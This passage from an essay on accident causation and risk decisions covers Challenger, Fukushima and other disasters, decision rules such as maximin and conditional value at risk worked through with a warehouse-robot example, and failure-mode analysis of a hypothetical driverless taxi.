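The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. Engineers had known about damage to the rings since the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981, when hot gas eroded one of them.

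The design of the space shuttle's booster joints did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings that sealed them. But the engineers studied the damage, estimated how bad it could get and concluded that the joints would still seal. The next shuttles returned safely. When more damage appeared, the engineers increasingly compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's rules, so a search for rule-breakers would have found little.

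The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, found a similar weakness in NASA's reasoning. In his appendix to its report (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman also objected to officials who claimed a "safety factor" of three because a ring had eroded only a third of the way through. He argued that if a bridge is designed not to crack and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor.

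The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence for the managers' figure over the estimate of 1 in 100. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The trouble with Vaughan's explanation is that engineers have to accept some surprises. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) suggests another reading of her evidence. Many parts of a complicated machine perform slightly differently than predicted, and before the accident nobody could be certain which differences were dangerous. NASA accepted many other anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle.

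But this does not fully excuse the launch. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. When they discussed temperature, they focused on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest. Somebody could have made that comparison before the launch, and the engineers had already identified temperature as a concern.

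### Downer: reasonable beliefs that were false

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, thinks that Turner's and Perrow's theories both leave out some unavoidable accidents. His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii on 28 April 1988, killing one flight attendant. Metal fatigue in a single structure caused the accident, so it was not one of the unlucky combinations of failures that Perrow describes.

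Boeing had planned for a torn fuselage, as Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Straps divided the skin into 10-inch panels, so that a tear would open a small flap and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing's engineers thought the worst tears would come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the tears stayed within the limit. To test for fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in the aircraft's lifetime, without producing a major crack.

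The test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had flown for years in warm, salty air. Its metal sheets had not bonded properly, so salt water got between them and corroded the metal. Tiny cracks formed beside a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one crack, which was too long for the straps to stop.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. Every test leaves something out, and engineers must rely on their existing beliefs to decide what is safe to omit. If one of those beliefs is wrong, the test may miss the same problem as the design. Boeing mistakenly believed that small cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them.

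Downer's theory has different practical consequences from Perrow's. According to Downer, the exact combination of failures at Three Mile Island might never recur, but other old 737s would probably have failed in the same way as the Aloha aircraft. Engineers can therefore learn a great deal from an epistemic accident if they find its cause. Downer attributes much of aviation's safety to decades of experience with very similar aircraft. Makers of an unfamiliar technology lack that experience, however carefully they test.

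The weak point in Downer's argument is the word "reasonable". The NTSB criticised Aloha's maintenance, and the industry already knew that flaws in some early 737s caused cracks. Downer replies that maintenance everywhere looks untidy under close inspection. That may be true, but it makes the category dangerously easy to use, because an organisation that failed to check an assumption can always call it reasonable afterwards. Downer shows convincingly that some well-founded beliefs will prove false, but showing that a particular accident came from one of them requires separate evidence.

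### Fukushima: ignorance, then inaction

The Fukushima nuclear disaster shows how the explanation for an accident can change. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, TEPCO, gave the following heights above the local sea-level datum in its 2012 accident report.

| Date | Event | Height |
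|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Tsunami assumed in the original design | 3.1 metres |
| 2002 | TEPCO's revised estimate | 5.7 metres |
| 2008 | TEPCO's internal trial calculation | 15.7 metres |
| 2011 | Typical flood level around reactors 1 to 4 | About 14 to 15 metres |

The ground around those four reactors was 10 metres above the datum, so the 2008 calculation implied a severe flood.

Downer argues that Fukushima was at least partly an epistemic accident. He writes that when TEPCO built the plant, the best available seismology underestimated the earthquakes that could occur offshore, and no engineering analysis could have predicted the disaster. He concedes in a footnote that this argument is weaker if operators must keep up with new science. From 2008, TEPCO had an estimate of tsunami height close to the actual one. Its managers doubted the assumptions behind the estimate, asked a committee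 of civil engineers to study the matter, and left the plant's defences largely unchanged.

TEPCO's defenders can point out that the estimate was right partly by luck, because it assumed a smaller earthquake than the one that struck, and the real wave came over a different part of the site than it predicted. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a sea wall based on the estimate would probably not have prevented the accident. A month later, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but a higher court overturned that order in 2025.

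But TEPCO could have acted without believing the tsunami estimate. Watertight doors and a spare generator on higher ground would have been modest precautions against even a small chance that it was right. Ignorance mainly explains the plant's original design, but inaction seems a much better explanation for why the plant was still vulnerable three years after the estimate.

### Organisations that seem to avoid disaster

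Researchers associated with the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Their answer, known as high-reliability theory, is that such organisations train constantly, learn from small errors and defer to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, so that on a carrier even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

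Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can understand what is happening. He doubted that an organisation could have both. The Berkeley researchers replied that they had found organisations that switched between the two, with a strict hierarchy for routine work and more local authority in an emergency.

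Studies that chose organisations for their good safety records have the opposite selection problem from accident inquiries, which look only at failures. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know whether the admired habits made these organisations safe. Aircraft carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times and see their mistakes quickly, so they have much more to learn from than an organisation trying to prevent something that has never happened.

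The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by looking for near-misses in the history of US nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, since the military took extraordinary care and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. Sagan still found a long series of dangerous incidents and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

Several of the incidents Sagan studied involved safety measures. In the 1960s, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so the crew could report whether a sudden silence from the base meant an attack or a breakdown. In January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base, headquarters might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, just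 as it would in a Soviet attack, so a safeguard against false alarms could have caused one.

According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan also added two organisational reasons to Perrow's account. People have limited ability to process information, and groups within an organisation protect their own interests, so they often fail to learn from accidents. These additions make the theory more realistic but also bring it closer to Turner's. The near-misses do not settle the dispute, because none led to a nuclear war. Supporters of high-reliability theory can credit the remaining safeguards each time, while supporters of Perrow can credit luck.

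### Ding: decisions made before anyone uses the system

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that both sides start too late, because they look mainly at how armed forces operate a system and neglect how they buy and develop its software. The US military has usually followed a "waterfall" process. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage.

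During the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's tracking became less accurate the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long. The programmers did not know how soldiers used the system, and better training in the battery would not have changed that.

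Ding's longest case is the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had data showing that it was climbing. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out themselves from readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had served on ships with earlier versions of the system. He recalls arguing unsuccessfully in the 1970s for the display to include the rate of change.

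Later events could have affected Jaffe's memory, so Ding also uses an audit of Aegis testing by Congress's General Accounting Office, which appeared three weeks after the accident but relied on interviews from September 1987 to March 1988. The audit found that crews in tests could work out roughly when and where a threat would appear. This is good evidence that the tests were too easy, though it does not show that anyone foresaw the altitude mistake.

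Ding's alternative is to involve users from the start and revise the software repeatedly. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, a US Air Force team that worked this way fixed its flight-planning software within 12 hours when demand overloaded it. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission and that a weapons failure would have different consequences. His four cases are also all American, and each accident had several causes. Still, the explanation fits Uber's test car, whose software never incorporated what the operators knew.

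### What would show that a disaster was foreseeable?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who already knew what had happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of that knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In his first experiment, people read a short passage about a real event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Some were told nothing more. Fischhoff told the others that one of the outcomes had happened, and he named a different outcome to each group. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

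People who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. The effect also occurred with false outcomes. People who believed the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% from those who did not know the outcome. Readers also changed their minds about which facts in the passage were relevant.

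In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have known. In a third, people overestimated what others had known. An investigator who tries to be fair may therefore still exaggerate how obvious a warning was.

A claim that a disaster was foreseeable needs evidence from before it happened. The best evidence is a written warning that specifically described the failure and reached someone with the power to act. Michelson's report on reactors, TEPCO's 2008 calculation and the Thiokol engineers' advice all meet this standard, and the council's complaint about Aberfan comes close. Downer cites no comparable warning for the Aloha aircraft, which supports his claim that the Aloha accident was of a different kind.

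Even a specific warning proves little unless we know how many similar warnings were false alarms. Suppose that one of the 2,000 reports sent to the nuclear regulator each year correctly warns of a disaster, and that a good reviewer would spot it but would also wrongly flag 5% of the others. The regulator would then have to investigate about 100 false alarms along with the real warning. Investigating them all might well be worthwhile to prevent a meltdown, but only an organisation willing to pay for the 100 extra investigations could foresee the disaster.

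Comparing failed systems with ones that did not fail is useful. *Accidents, Normal* criticises investigators who find two suspicious conditions at a wrecked plant but do not visit other plants that have both conditions and run safely. Such visits could show whether the conditions were dangerous or merely common, but they could also mislead. Before Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times without causing a core to melt, and a manager could easily have found that reassuring.

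The most direct way to test whether a disaster was foreseeable is to hide the outcome from the people judging it. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people the same evidence about whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those who did not know whether a flood had followed, 24% thought the precaution was necessary. Of those who knew that it had, 57% thought the city was negligent for not taking it. An accident inquiry could do the same by giving engineers the failed plant's records up to the day before the accident, mixed with records from similar plants that did not fail. If the engineers could not pick out the plant that failed, it would be hard to blame its managers for missing the danger.

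## How severe a case should a designer plan for?

Designers of autonomous systems must decide what to do about each hazard they foresee. TEPCO's managers faced the same kind of decision. The company had calculated that a 15.7-metre tsunami could reach Fukushima, and they had to decide whether to pay for protection against a wave that might never come. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for such decisions, and they can give different answers to the same problem.

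### Four decision rules

Suppose a designer has a few options and a list of states the world could be in, such as "everything works" and "the software has a serious fault". Let u(a, s) be the payoff of option a in state s, and p(s) the probability of that state.

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability:

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), summed over all states s

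Under maximin, the designer ignores probabilities, finds the worst payoff of each option and chooses the option whose worst payoff is best:

choose the a with the largest value of [minimum over s of u(a, s)]

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. The regret of an option is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. The designer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

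r(a, s) = [maximum over all options b of u(b, s)] − u(a, s)

choose the a with the smallest value of [maximum over s of r(a, s)]

Maximin works even if the designer can only rank the outcomes from best to worst. The other rules require numbers for how much better or worse each outcome is.

Conditional value at risk comes from finance. Many investors use a simpler measure, value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio has, say, a 99% chance of not exceeding. It gives no information about how bad the remaining 1% could be. Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average over that last 1%, or "average of the 100p% worst losses" as Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, put it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that it can be calculated as

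CVaR(a) = minimum over t of [t + E(max(L − t, 0)) / q]

where L is the loss from option a (a gain counts as a negative loss), q is the fraction of worst outcomes to average over, E means the expected value, and t is a threshold that the formula adjusts until the total is as small as possible. The designer chooses the option with the lowest result.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out that the value at risk of two portfolios combined can exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. The same can happen with robots. Suppose two robots each have an independent 0.8% chance of causing a serious accident this year. At the 99% level, each has a value at risk of zero, so an analyst who checks them separately misses the risk. The chance that at least one causes an accident is about 1.6%, which is above the 1% cutoff, so the value at risk for the pair is greater than zero.

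### The rules applied to warehouse robots

Suppose the warehouse company from earlier can let its robots work in every aisle (full deployment), only in aisles closed to people (limited deployment), or not at all. Each year there is a 1 in 2,000 (0.0005) chance that a software fault makes the robots ignore obstacles. The payoffs below are invented and in thousands of dollars a year, with injuries counted as costs for the sake of the arithmetic.

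| Option | Normal year | Fault | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average over worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | −20,000 | **89.95** | −20,000 | 20,000 | −905 |
| Limited | 80 | −50 | 79.935 | −50 | **50** | **73.5** |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 | 0 |

By expected value, the company should choose full deployment, because a loss of 20,000 with probability 0.0005 lowers the average by only 10. Limited deployment becomes the better choice once the fault probability exceeds 20/19,970, or about 1 in 1,000. Above that level, the extra 20 earned in a normal year no longer makes up, on average, for the extra 19,950 lost in a year with a fault. Full deployment is therefore the wrong choice if the true probability is slightly more than twice the engineers' estimate.

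The company might also think that losing $20 million is more than 200 times as bad as losing $100,000, since the larger loss could bankrupt it. Economists account for this by replacing money with "utility", a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. If the company considers the larger loss just over 400 times as bad, it should choose limited deployment even at 1 in 2,000. So someone who maximises expected utility can be quite cautious.

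Under maximin, the company chooses not to deploy. It gives up 80 in 1,999 years out of 2,000 to avoid losing 50 in the remaining year.

Under minimax regret, the company chooses limited deployment, which is at most 50 worse than the best option in either state. But this rule has the odd flaw that adding an option the company rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the company could also leave its robots idle and keep staff on standby to take over a rival's orders if the same fault hits the rival's robots. This would earn 70 if the fault occurs and cost 50 otherwise. Its maximum regret is 150, so the company rejects it. Yet the best payoff in a fault is now 70, which raises the maximum regret of limited deployment from 50 to 120, while that of no deployment is still 100. The company therefore switches from limited deployment to none.

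Conditional value at risk at the 99% level is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. The fault has a probability of 0.05%, so it makes up a twentieth of those outcomes, and the rest are normal years. For full deployment, the average is 0.05 × (−20,000) + 0.95 × 100 = −905. For limited deployment, it is 0.05 × (−50) + 0.95 × 80 = 73.5, which is the best of the three. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same results. Value at risk at the 99% level would not reflect the fault, because its probability is below 1%, and full deployment would appear as a safe gain of 100.

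The 1% figure is arbitrary, but limited deployment comes out best for any fraction from about 0.08% to 50%. Averaging over all outcomes gives the expected value, and averaging over the worst 0.05% leads to the same choice as maximin.

None of these rules helps with a fault that nobody listed, because the table has no column for it. Expected value and conditional value at risk also depend on the probability of 0.0005, which is hard to estimate because it is so small.

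### How nuclear regulators set a limit

Nuclear regulators have traditionally specified accidents that a plant must survive and required the designer to show that it would. The most severe of these are the design-basis events.

In the United States, the events a nuclear reactor must be designed to survive include a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel and the sudden stopping of the largest pump that circulates water through the core, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the criteria for surviving them. In a lesser disturbance, for instance, the pressure in the reactor vessel must stay within 110% of its design value. For earthquakes, floods and other external events, the NRC expects the analysis to cover the worst event expected at each site, plus a margin.

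A warehouse robot could have a design-basis event too. The robot described earlier brakes when it detects a person within 2 metres, but needs 4.4 metres to stop from full speed on a wet floor. The designers can plan for a wet floor by limiting the robot's speed to about 1.3 metres per second, a third slower, or they can leave wet floors outside the design basis and keep the speed, but must then rely on somebody to keep the floor dry.

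This approach gives designers a clear target that they can show they have met without agreeing on a probability. But probability still affects which accidents the regulator requires them to plan for. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses that term for accidents that could happen but that designers did not fully consider because they seemed too unlikely. The NRC still analyses them to find out how much a design can withstand.

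Severity also depends on what else goes wrong. The traditional analysis allows for the chosen accident plus a single failure in the active safety equipment, while Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. A plant that can survive a huge broken pipe may still melt down after a stuck valve if the operators misunderstand what is happening.

The limits can also rest on a false assumption that failures are independent. Before Fukushima, US nuclear plants already had to withstand a "station blackout", the loss of alternating-current power, for a specified time. But the rule was based on the assumption that only one reactor would lose power at a site with several. The NRC noted this after Fukushima, where one tsunami affected several reactors at once.

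In response, the NRC's 2019 rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, requires plants to have strategies for extreme natural events that assume "a loss of all ac power" (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). According to Power Magazine, plants must be able to keep cooling the core and the spent fuel, and preserve the containment around the reactor. Planners can therefore prepare for the loss of power without first deciding which flood or earthquake will cause it.

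The NRC commissioners disagreed about how much the post-Fukushima safety rule should require. The final version dropped some of the draft's requirements, including ones on training and drills, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. A regulator that plans for events beyond the design basis still has to decide how much preparation is enough.

### The case for worst-case reasoning

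In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) argues that modern societies equate probabilistic thinking with reason. He wants people to balance it with "possibilistic" thinking, which emphasises how bad the consequences could be. In an interview about the book, he gives the example of airline passengers, who know that crashes are very rare but also what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both facts.

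Clarke also points out that people buy life insurance although they will probably not die today, and that we call those who do not buy it irresponsible. This example is weaker than it looks, because someone who maximises expected utility would often buy insurance too, and would use the probability of death to judge whether the price was fair. His account of Hurricane Katrina is better evidence. Before the storm, his book outlined a worst case in which New Orleans flooded, and he says that engineers knew how to prevent the flooding. Officials could have prepared for this scenario without knowing when it would happen.

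Another argument is that losses from disasters can have a "heavy tail", meaning that extreme losses are rare but become less likely only slowly as they get bigger. Suppose the smallest loss from an accident is 1 unit and the chance that a loss exceeds x units is 1/x^1.1. The average loss is then 11 units. More than half of that average comes from the worst 1 in 1,000 accidents, which each cause a loss of more than 530 units. A company with records of 100 accidents has a 90% chance of having recorded none of these, so the average in its records will probably be much too low. If the exponent were 1 or less, the average would be infinite and a comparison of expected values would be meaningless. Real losses have some upper limit, but the average may depend almost entirely on where that limit is.

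In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke argues that large disasters do not form a meaningful distribution resembling a normal curve. This is a good reason to distrust averages based on short records. But an analyst can still use a heavy-tailed distribution if they know its shape.

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this kind of caution into policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two prominent versions. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger version, from the 1998 Wingspread Conference, calls for precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry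 out the activity.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the idea precise in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), borrowing from John Rawls's theory of justice. Sunstein (2024) quotes one of his examples in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. With option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. With option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. You know nothing about the probabilities. Most people would choose B, as maximin requires.

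Gardiner argues that maximin is reasonable under four conditions:

- The decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

These conditions do not justify maximin's answer for the warehouse. The company cares about the 80 it would earn from limited deployment, and it could accept a loss of 50. Now suppose the only choice is between full and limited deployment, and nobody can estimate the chance of a fault. Gardiner's conditions then support limited deployment, because the extra 20 from full deployment is a small gain and a loss of 20,000 could be unacceptable.

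The requirement that threats be realistic seems to reintroduce probability, since anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has judged it very unlikely. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that this requirement is the one point on which all scholars of the principle seem to agree. David Resnik, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, answers that a threat can be plausible on scientific grounds, such as an analogy with past cases, even if no one can assign it a numerical probability. That seems right, but it leaves much room for disagreement about which threats qualify. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions even in its main examples, and argues that several practices from navigation fit those intuitions better.

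### The case against, and the replies

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that she would have to fly to. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

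His underlying objection is that behaviour should not depend entirely on an unlikely event, however unlikely it is. The objection also applies to the warehouse, because a company following maximin would leave its robots switched off even if engineers cut the chance of a fault from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in a trillion.

This rules out maximin as a general rule, but Rawls, as Sunstein points out, proposed it only as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Harsanyi accepted that maximin gives reasonable answers in some situations, but said that expected utility gives roughly the same answers there. His example also does not meet Gardiner's first condition, because air travel has a long safety record.

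Defenders of expected utility can reply that the condition is never met. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this does not mean the dogs know the odds. Similarly, a manager who approves a robot acts as if the risk were acceptable, but the approval is not evidence that it is.

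Still, Sunstein thinks total ignorance of the probabilities is rare, and that regulators can usually give at least a range. They can then look for a break-even point. The warehouse company does not need an exact probability if its engineers agree on whether a fault is more or less likely than 1 in 1,000.

Sunstein's best-known criticism, made in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each of these options creates some risk. A ban on genetically modified crops, for example, might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

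Safeguards can cause harm themselves. Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over for safety, and Uber's designers delayed emergency braking partly because needless hard stops are dangerous too. Suppose that a driverless car brakes hard for 1,000 false alarms for every pedestrian it saves, and that one hard stop in 20,000 causes a serious injury when another car runs into it. Braking then causes one serious injury for every 20 lives saved. If the rate were one in 500, braking would cause two serious injuries for every life saved. A designer can't tell from the worst case alone which of these rates applies.

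According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's critics say that he attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. They argue that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein has also called the weaker versions trivial, since everyone already accepts that precautions don't require certainty. But regulators often disregarded early warnings because nobody had proved that a substance was harmful, as happened with asbestos and lung disease, which suggests that not everyone accepted this.

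Sunstein rejects the strong principle but supports planning for the worst case in some circumstances. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defended precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians tend to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits distant. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, conventional cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case. The other two involve heavy tails and unknown probabilities.

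He also considers a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with some very bad but not catastrophic hazards that have up to a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend its whole budget on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely. The same could happen to a robot maker with a limited number of engineers.

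In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to imagining the worst outcome and then acting as though it were certain. He says people who do this weigh a decision's risks but not its benefits, demand proof that the worst outcome is impossible, and focus on what they can imagine instead of what they know. He adds that the method can support any position. One person can oppose a nuclear plant because it might melt down, and another can support it because without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy.

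A calculation from 1982 supports his concern. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories estimated for the NRC that the worst release from the Indian Point nuclear plant, near New York, could kill about 50,000 people. People often treated this as a measure of the plant's risk, although the researchers were testing how the consequences changed with the size of the release. The NRC later said that its early research on severe accidents had used unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

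Clarke would probably agree with part of this, since he wants possibilistic thinking to balance probabilistic thinking, not replace it. Schneier also believes that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. For a new autonomous system, that is the developer, so Schneier's position is closer to the Wingspread version than his tone suggests. But he would not make the developer prove that a disaster could never happen.

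His point that the method can support any position is harder to answer. In the warehouse example, not deploying robots has a payoff of 0 in both states. This assumes that nothing bad happens without robots, but workers can hurt their backs lifting shelves by hand. If an analyst puts the worst payoff of not deploying at −60, maximin favours limited deployment instead. The result depends on how hard the analyst has looked for the dangers of the status quo, and people tend to scrutinise new things more.

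### When the worst case deserves extra weight

Maximin is not defensible as a general rule, and neither is relying on expected value when nobody knows the probabilities. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by avoiding it. A designer can often answer these questions without knowing the probabilities. He imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Regulators following maximin would ban it, but they should probably accept the chance of a fairly small loss.

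It also matters whether the loss is reversible. A company that starts with limited deployment can expand the next year if all goes well, having lost only a year's extra profit. If it starts with full deployment and someone dies, it cannot undo the death. Starting small therefore gives the company time to learn, provided that it uses the time to look for faults. Waiting can also do serious harm, particularly if the new system would prevent accidents that people are having now.

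One practical compromise is to ask for a credible range of probabilities and compare the options by their expected value at the least favourable end. Suppose the warehouse's engineers can only narrow the chance of a fault to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Across that range, the expected value of full deployment falls from about 98 to −101, while that of limited deployment stays between about 79 and 80. Limited deployment is therefore worth 18 less than full deployment if the chance is 1 in 10,000, but about 180 more if it is 1 in 100. The company would choose limited deployment, whereas under maximin it would have to switch the robots off.

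The case for caution is much weaker if caution greatly reduces earnings. If limited deployment earned only 10 in a normal year, full deployment would have the higher expected value unless the chance of a fault exceeded about 1 in 220. The company would then need much better evidence of danger before it gave up most of the benefit. But when the probabilities are unknown, the loss is irreversible and caution sacrifices little, a designer has good reason to give the worst case more weight than its estimated probability would justify. Sunstein acknowledges that people who follow this advice may take some unnecessary precautions, and he is willing to accept that.

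## How do failure-mode analysis, fault trees and STPA find hazards?

A decision rule can weigh only the faults in the designer's table, and engineers have three main methods for filling in that table. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each part of a system could fail. With a fault tree, they work back from a disaster to its causes. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked.

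A hypothetical driverless taxi shows how the methods' results differ. After a collision, its software must decide whether to stay put or pull over to the kerb. The taxi has two contact sensors in its front bumper, cameras on its roof and sides, and a radio link to a remote worker who can order it to move or stay. The scores and probabilities are invented.

### FMEA: one part at a time

The US armed forces published a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. NASA's contractors later used it on the Apollo programme, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s. The analyst lists the ways each part or function could fail and traces the effect of each failure up to the whole vehicle. The analyst then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for the severity of its worst effect, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect in time. Multiplying the three scores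 gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Drops out | Remote worker cannot see what happened or order the taxi to stay put | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| Parking brake | Releases after the taxi has stopped | Taxi rolls onto a person lying in the road | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
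| Cabin speaker | Stays silent | Passengers do not know why the taxi has stopped | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Contact sensor (one of two) | Gives no signal | None, because the other sensor still detects the impact | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |

An analyst who fills in the whole worksheet has to think about every part, including dull ones like the cabin speaker. Here the radio link ranks highest, so a designer might add a second link on a different network.

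But the parking brake and the cabin speaker both score 60, although one failure could kill somebody and the other would only annoy the passengers. Each score is a product of ranks, and multiplying ranks makes little sense. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has shown that it is three and a third times as bad. Also, if each step up the occurrence scale means that a failure happens ten times as often, going from 2 to 3 raises the product by half, but going from 8 to 9 raises it by only an eighth.

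Even the order of the list depends on how the team numbers its scales. If the team rated the same taxi on scales from 0 to 9 instead of from 1 to 10, the brake would score 9 × 1 × 2 = 18 and the speaker 2 × 4 × 3 = 24, so the team would fix the speaker first.

In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint FMEA handbook that dropped the risk priority number. Instead of multiplying the scores, analysts now look up each combination in a table that gives an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. The result still depends on the analysts' guesses. In the handbook's table for designs, the brake's scores of 10, 2 and 3 are low priority, like the speaker's, because the team thinks the failure is rare and easy to detect. With an occurrence score of 4 instead of 2, the brake would be high priority.

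A more basic limitation is that analysts usually assume that only one thing fails at a time and that everything else is normal, including the commands each part receives. The row for the contact sensor therefore looks reassuring, and no row covers the failure of both sensors. The table also has no row for a taxi that pulls over when it should have stayed put, if its software gave the command and its steering and brakes responded correctly. An analyst can list failing to pull over, or pulling over without a command, but pulling over on command counts as success.

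Software that learns from examples is especially hard to fit into a worksheet, because it rarely just stops working. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest questions that an analyst can ask about such a component:

- How often does it give an acceptable answer?
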